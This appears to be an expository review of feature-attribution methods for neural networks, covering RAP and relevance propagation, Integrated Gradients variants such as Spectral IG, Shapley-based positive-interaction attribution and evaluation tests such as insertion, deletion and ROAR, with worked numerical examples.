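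The main paper on RAP reports no such test. Nam, Choi and Lee report one for RSP on VGG-16 and describe the maps as "extremely distorted" compared with the originals. They show pictures but give no numerical measure of similarity. Some distortion is also expected because RSP's starting map uses gradients from the last layers. The pictures show that the last layers affect the result, but not whether the fine detail added in lower layers also depends on them.

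There is a theoretical reason to worry about RAP. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied rules that pass down only positive shares, such as LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. Under these rules, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. They proved that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one, which maps every input to a multiple of the same vector. Suppose two neurons pass their relevance to the same two neurons below, one splitting it 60/40 and the other 40/60. A difference of 1 between their relevance values shrinks to 0.2 after one such layer and 0.008 after three. The last layers determine the predicted class, but they have almost no effect on the relevance that reaches the pixels.

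Their experiments on 200 ImageNet pictures supported this. The affected methods gave almost identical maps for the true class and for a random one. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although its matrices contain negative entries. Input times gradient and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, did not converge. Sixt and colleagues name RAP among the methods they left out.

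Whether the argument carries over to RAP therefore has to be inferred. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because RAP's subtraction can make entries negative. But in a simple case the subtraction only slows the convergence. Suppose every layer has two active neurons. The first receives +5 from the first neuron below and −3 from the second, and the second receives the reverse. If all the relevance is on one neuron, RAP passes down 1 and 0.375, then subtracts 0.1875 from each, leaving 0.8125 and 0.1875. The difference between the two neurons shrinks from 1 to 0.625, and after ten layers it is about 0.009. Scaling the shares down instead of subtracting would shrink it to 0.45 in a single layer. Under the basic LRP rule the shares are 2.5 and −1.5, so the difference grows to 4.

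Real layers are much less regular, so the example doesn't prove that RAP converges in VGG-16, but it does fit the finding that RAP's maps for two classes look alike. RAP also favors strongly active neurons, and randomizing the last layers doesn't change the activations below them. It therefore seems likely that RAP would do poorly on a test that randomized only the last few layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists failing this kind of test as a common fault of modified backpropagation rules, with Guided Backprop as the example.

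There does not seem to be a test of RAP itself from 2025 or 2026, or a thorough independent test from any year. The most relevant recent work is the theory by Zheng and colleagues, which covers Guided Backprop, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, and two related methods. They prove that in a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights, these methods approximately reproduce the input image, so an untrained network can produce a heatmap with a recognisable object in it. They suggest reading such heatmaps as the information the network took from the image, not as scores for how much each pixel mattered. The proof does not cover RAP, because it relies on filtering out negative terms, which RAP counts by magnitude. But it is a good reason not to treat the sharpness of a RAP heatmap as evidence that the explanation is right.

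## Paths, baselines and interactions in the later work of Choi's group

RAP and RSP are exceptions in Choi's work on attribution. The papers his group at KAIST has published since 2022 mostly start from gradients or game theory, and they mention relevance propagation as one of several earlier families of methods. Path methods like IG give the same map for any two networks that compute the same function, which RAP does not guarantee. Their scores also add up to the change in output without a correction like RAP's subtraction. But they need a path from the baseline to the image, and the map can depend heavily on that path.

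In a network with two input pixels and the output $x_1 x_2$, raising both pixels from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. Along IG's straight line, each pixel gets ½. If the path raises pixel 1 first, the output stays at 0 during that step, so pixel 1 gets 0 and pixel 2 gets 1. The opposite order swaps these scores. The scores sum to 1 in all three cases, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one path over another.

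### Masked images and random paths

Jeon, Jeong and Choi (2022), in *Distilled Gradient Aggregation*, replaced the continuous path with a sequence of masked images. They score each pixel with input times gradient, plus an equal share of what the network's bias terms contribute. They black out the pixels with the weakest scores, score the masked image, and repeat 30 times with a growing mask. A second mask, which matters most in the early rounds, hides the top 10% of pixels. Without it, a human face kept a strong score to the end in an explanation of "French horn". The final map adds up the positive scores from all rounds, so it no longer satisfies completeness.

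The group evaluates most of its methods with insertion and deletion scores. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture, restores the pixels, highest-scored first, and averages the network's confidence in the class as they are restored. A deletion test removes the pixels in the same order. Good maps should have high insertion scores and low deletion scores. On ImageNet with VGG-16, Distilled Gradient Aggregation scored 0.434 for insertion (run in reverse, removing the lowest-scored pixels first) and 0.023 for deletion, compared with 0.096 and 0.036 for IG.

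The insertion result probably overstates the method's performance a little, because the method builds its map by blacking out low-scored pixels and the test does much the same. Another test removed random patches and compared the change in output with the sum of the patches' scores. Distilled Gradient Aggregation had the highest correlation of the six methods on ResNet-18, but its correlation never exceeded 0.101, where 1 would be perfect. Jeon and colleagues concede that the notion of a better attribution method is still vague.

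Jeon, Jeong and Choi returned to continuous paths in *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution* (2023). They start from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of possible pictures into regions and is linear within each. For each pixel, a path method averages the gradients of the regions its path crosses, weighted by how far the pixel moves in each. Another path crosses other regions, so they average over many random paths rather than rely on a single sample. A stick-breaking process, which cuts a unit length into random pieces, sets how far each pixel moves at each step, and no pixel moves backward. In the two-pixel example, averaging the two orders gives each pixel ½. The average satisfies completeness because every path does.

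This method scored 0.443 for insertion and 0.019 for deletion on VGG-16. A setting controls how irregular the paths are. Nearly straight paths reproduce IG's noise, while very irregular ones reduce the noise on the object but leave a checkered pattern in the background.

### Spectral Integrated Gradients

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) returned to a single path. Spectral IG adds the image's coarse structure first, whereas IG brightens everything at the same rate. With IG, fine texture and noise are therefore present from the first step, and networks are often sensitive to them.

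To do this, it applies a singular value decomposition to the difference between the image $x$ and the baseline $x'$, treating each colour channel as a matrix:

$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term is a simple pattern, a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is its strength. In photographs, the strong patterns tend to hold broad shapes and contrasts, and the weak ones texture and noise. The path then fades the patterns in as $t$ goes from 0 to 1:

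$$\gamma(t) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(t)\, \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \phi_i(t) = \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{t - s_i}{\omega},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

$$s_i = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

Pattern $i$ starts to enter at $s_i$ and is complete at $s_i + \omega$, where the overlap $\omega$ is 0.4 by default. With singular values of 10 and 2, the stronger pattern enters from 0 to 0.4 and the weaker one from $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ to 0.88. The picture does not change between 0.4 and 0.48 or after 0.88, though a real picture has many more patterns to fill such gaps. At $\omega = 1$ all the patterns enter together, which is ordinary IG. The scores are computed as in any path method, by summing the gradient times the change in the pixel over 200 steps.

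The main test uses DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, and a higher value is better. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) introduced it because half-empty pictures look unlike anything the network saw in training, which can distort both scores. Subtracting one from the other removes the distortion they share. The table gives DiffID for ResNet18. Blur IG moves from a blurred picture to the sharp one, and SAMP searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on few pixels.

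| Method | ImageNet | Oxford Pet | Oxford Flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral IG | 0.3422 | 0.5210 | 0.2533 |
| Blur IG | 0.3122 | 0.5462 | 0.2629 |
| SAMP | 0.2880 | 0.4655 | 0.2751 |
| IG | 0.1589 | 0.3790 | 0.1769 |

Spectral IG more than doubles IG's score on ImageNet, but scores below Blur IG on the pet pictures and below both Blur IG and SAMP on the flowers. With VGG16 and InceptionV3 it has the highest DiffID on all three datasets, so it ranks first in seven of nine comparisons. Its average over the nine is 0.407, well above IG's 0.288 but only slightly above the 0.390 of Blur IG, the best older method. The comparison leaves out both Distilled Gradient Aggregation and the random paths of 2023. IG's insertion score on ImageNet with VGG-16 is 0.096 in those papers and 0.309 here, so the test procedures must differ and the papers' scores can't be compared with these.

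Much of Spectral IG's advantage over IG seems to come from the black baseline. On 500 ImageNet pictures, Spectral IG scored 0.3453 and IG 0.1564 when both started from black. When both started from a blurred copy, Spectral IG scored 0.3138 and IG 0.3036. This makes sense because a blurred copy already contains the coarse structure that Spectral IG would add first. An IG user could get most of the improvement by changing the baseline, although Spectral IG from black scored highest of the four.

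Raising the overlap setting $\omega$ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered DiffID in eight of the nine comparisons, often sharply. For ResNet18 on the pet pictures, it fell from 0.5180 to 0.3631, which is below IG's score. Kim and colleagues suggest that the path becomes too similar to IG's. Another possible explanation is that the method works mostly because the strongest pattern is complete before the weakest ones start. The strongest is complete at $\omega$ and the weakest start near $1-\omega$, so they overlap once $\omega$ exceeds 0.5. But coarse-to-fine order is not enough by itself. A path built from a discrete cosine transform, which sorts patterns by fineness, averaged 0.2726, slightly worse than plain IG.

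### Retraining, and what an optimal path guarantees

The insertion and deletion tests use altered pictures of a kind the network was never trained on. A retraining test called ROAR avoids this. It replaces the highest-scored pixels in the dataset's pictures with average values, trains a new network on the altered pictures, and measures its accuracy. If the map found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall steeply. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, replacing the half of the pixels that Spectral IG scored highest reduced accuracy to about 30%, the lowest of the methods tested.

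The retrained network can use different features from the original, though. Suppose the original recognised horses only by their heads, when legs would have worked just as well. A map that correctly marked the heads would score badly, because the new network would learn to use the legs. ROAR measures how much information about the class the marked pixels contain, which can differ from how much the original network relied on them.

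Spectral IG's path also has a mathematical justification. If the path may use only $k$ patterns, the $k$ strongest singular components give the closest possible approximation to the full difference. Kim and colleagues add that this justifies how they build the path but does not make the attributions faithful. They are right, because the path depends only on the image and the baseline, so two networks that rely on quite different things get the same path.

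The order can also determine which feature gets the credit. Suppose a picture has a broad shape $a$ and a fine texture $b$, each going from 0 to 1, and the network's confidence is $\min(1, a+b)$, so that either is enough. IG gives each ½, because the confidence rises until both are half in place and then stays flat. A path that completes the shape first gives the shape 1 and the texture 0. Both maps satisfy completeness, but the second doesn't show that the network would recognise the picture from the texture alone. Spectral IG attributes the confidence after the softmax, which cannot rise above 1, so such cases could be common. Using the raw class score instead lowered DiffID in all nine comparisons.

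The coarse-first idea is also specific to images. In a pilot study on text, Spectral IG with $\omega = 0.4$ scored 0.2227 on film reviews with the language model DistilBERT, while IG scored 0.2720. Apparently, the strongest pattern in a table of word vectors does not necessarily capture the main meaning of the sentence.

In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) present a related method that aims to keep the pictures along the path realistic. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. At each step they change only the numbers to which the classifier is least sensitive, then rebuild the picture and take the gradient there. Their proof that the path stays among realistic pictures assumes a perfect autoencoder, and they describe the practical effect as a bias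 toward plausible pictures. This path does take account of the classifier, but the autoencoder also influences the explanation.

### Keeping only the positive interactions

Redundant features are the subject of the group's most theoretical paper, Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*. The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The players here are the pixels, and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the pixels in $S$ are present. Let the players join one at a time, record how much the output changes when player $i$ joins, and average this over all possible orders:

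$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big( v(\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - v(\pi^i) \Big)$$

Here $\pi^i$ is the set of players who join before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The shares always add up to the total earnings. This property is called efficiency and is the same idea as completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes path methods as the continuous version of this average, and the two orders in the $x_1x_2$ example are a small instance of it.

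Now take two pixels, either of which suffices for an output of 1. Whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. Chang and colleagues trace the halving to a negative interaction. They define the interaction between $i$ and $j$, given that the players in $T$ are already present, as the difference that $j$ makes to the effect of $i$:

$$I_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

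They then prove that the Shapley value equals a player's effect when alone plus a weighted sum of its interactions:

$$\phi_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j \neq i}\, \sum_{T} \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} I_{ij}(T)$$

For the two pixels, the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ and its weight is ½, so each pixel gets $1 - ½ = ½$. The new rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions, replaces $I_{ij}(T)$ with $\max(I_{ij}(T), 0)$. The negative interaction becomes 0, so each pixel gets 1 and the scores sum to 2, although the output is 1.

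They justify this by arguing that efficiency only makes sense if cooperation is beneficial. If no interaction is negative, joining the full team is rational for every player, the new rule agrees with the Shapley value, and the scores sum correctly. But neural networks contain maximum operations and saturating functions, where features often make one another redundant, and a fixed total then gives some useful features low scores. In one of their examples, the output is the sum of two maxima, one over features worth 1, 1, 1 and 4 and the other over features worth 6, 6, 6 and 7. The Shapley value gives the 4 a score of 3.25 and the 7 a score of 2.5, which they call counterintuitive. The new rule gives them scores of 4 and 7.

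The Shapley value is less clearly wrong here. Removing the 7 lowers the output by only 1, because a 6 takes its place, while removing the 4 lowers it by 3, so the network depends more on the 4. The new rule measures what a feature could contribute, whereas the Shapley value comes closer to measuring what would be lost without it. If we add a third pixel to the redundant pair, one that contributes 1 by itself and has no substitute, the Shapley values are ½, ½ and 1, while the new rule gives 1, 1 and 1. The new rule's scores don't distinguish the indispensable pixel from the replaceable ones, or show that the redundant pair's scores count the same unit of output.

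The new rule handles evidence against a label less well. Suppose pixel 1 alone produces an output of 1, and pixel 2 does nothing alone but cancels pixel 1 when both are present. The Shapley values are ½ and −½. Under the new rule they are 1 and 0, so pixel 2 looks irrelevant, although removing it would raise the output from 0 to 1. Like RAP, the new rule keeps negative parts from hiding a feature but cannot show what counted against the label. Chang and colleagues partly acknowledge this, warning that discarding negative interactions could mislead where a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression.

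For real networks, they estimate the interactions from changes in the gradient over random orders. They divided ImageNet pictures into 400 patches and restored the patches, starting with the highest-scored, until the network's class probabilities almost matched the original ones. The new rule needed 203 patches on average, compared with 272 for KernelSHAP (a sampling method for Shapley values), 282 for their own Shapley estimate and 343 for IG. This is good evidence that the new rule's ranking finds a sufficient set of patches sooner, though it still needed about half the patches. On some individual pictures KernelSHAP did better in insertion and deletion, possibly because of errors in the gradient approximation. Getting stable results took about three minutes per picture.

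They also applied the rule to a BERT language model trained to judge film reviews. In a negative review, the Shapley estimate highlighted only "hardly be", while the new rule highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". The longer phrase is easier to understand, but a few selected reviews don't show that it better reflects how BERT reached its decision.

### RAP in a toolkit, and explanations for a bank

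RAP remains in use through the group's software. *PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that inspects a user's network, recommends attribution methods that can run on it, tunes their settings and scores the results. The toolkit offers RAP for images, text and time series, and for convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, but the evidence for RAP comes from image classifiers. Transformers' attention layers also multiply activations by one another, which RAP's published formulas for weighted sums don't cover. The toolkit's recommendation means that RAP can run on such a network, but someone would still have to test whether it produces good maps.

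In the toolkit's medical example, Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to label slices of CT scans as "tumor" or "normal", then used 14 methods to explain its decisions. The maps from RAP and the LRP variants highlighted the liver and very little of the other organs. But their scoring counted healthy liver as correct along with the tumours, on the grounds that the network might use the liver's shape. A map could therefore score well without showing whether the network had found the tumour. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 31 developers and researchers. Of these, 27 had used explanation methods before, and 70% of those 27 said the explanations were difficult to trust.

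In November 2025, the group and the Korean bank KakaoBank presented a way to explain a model's decisions with a few well-chosen baselines instead of hundreds. According to AlphaGalileo's *KAIST-KakaoBank Speeds Up 'Explainable AI' by 11 Times* (2025), the method was 8.5 times faster on average than using all the baselines and kept up to 93.5% of the accuracy.
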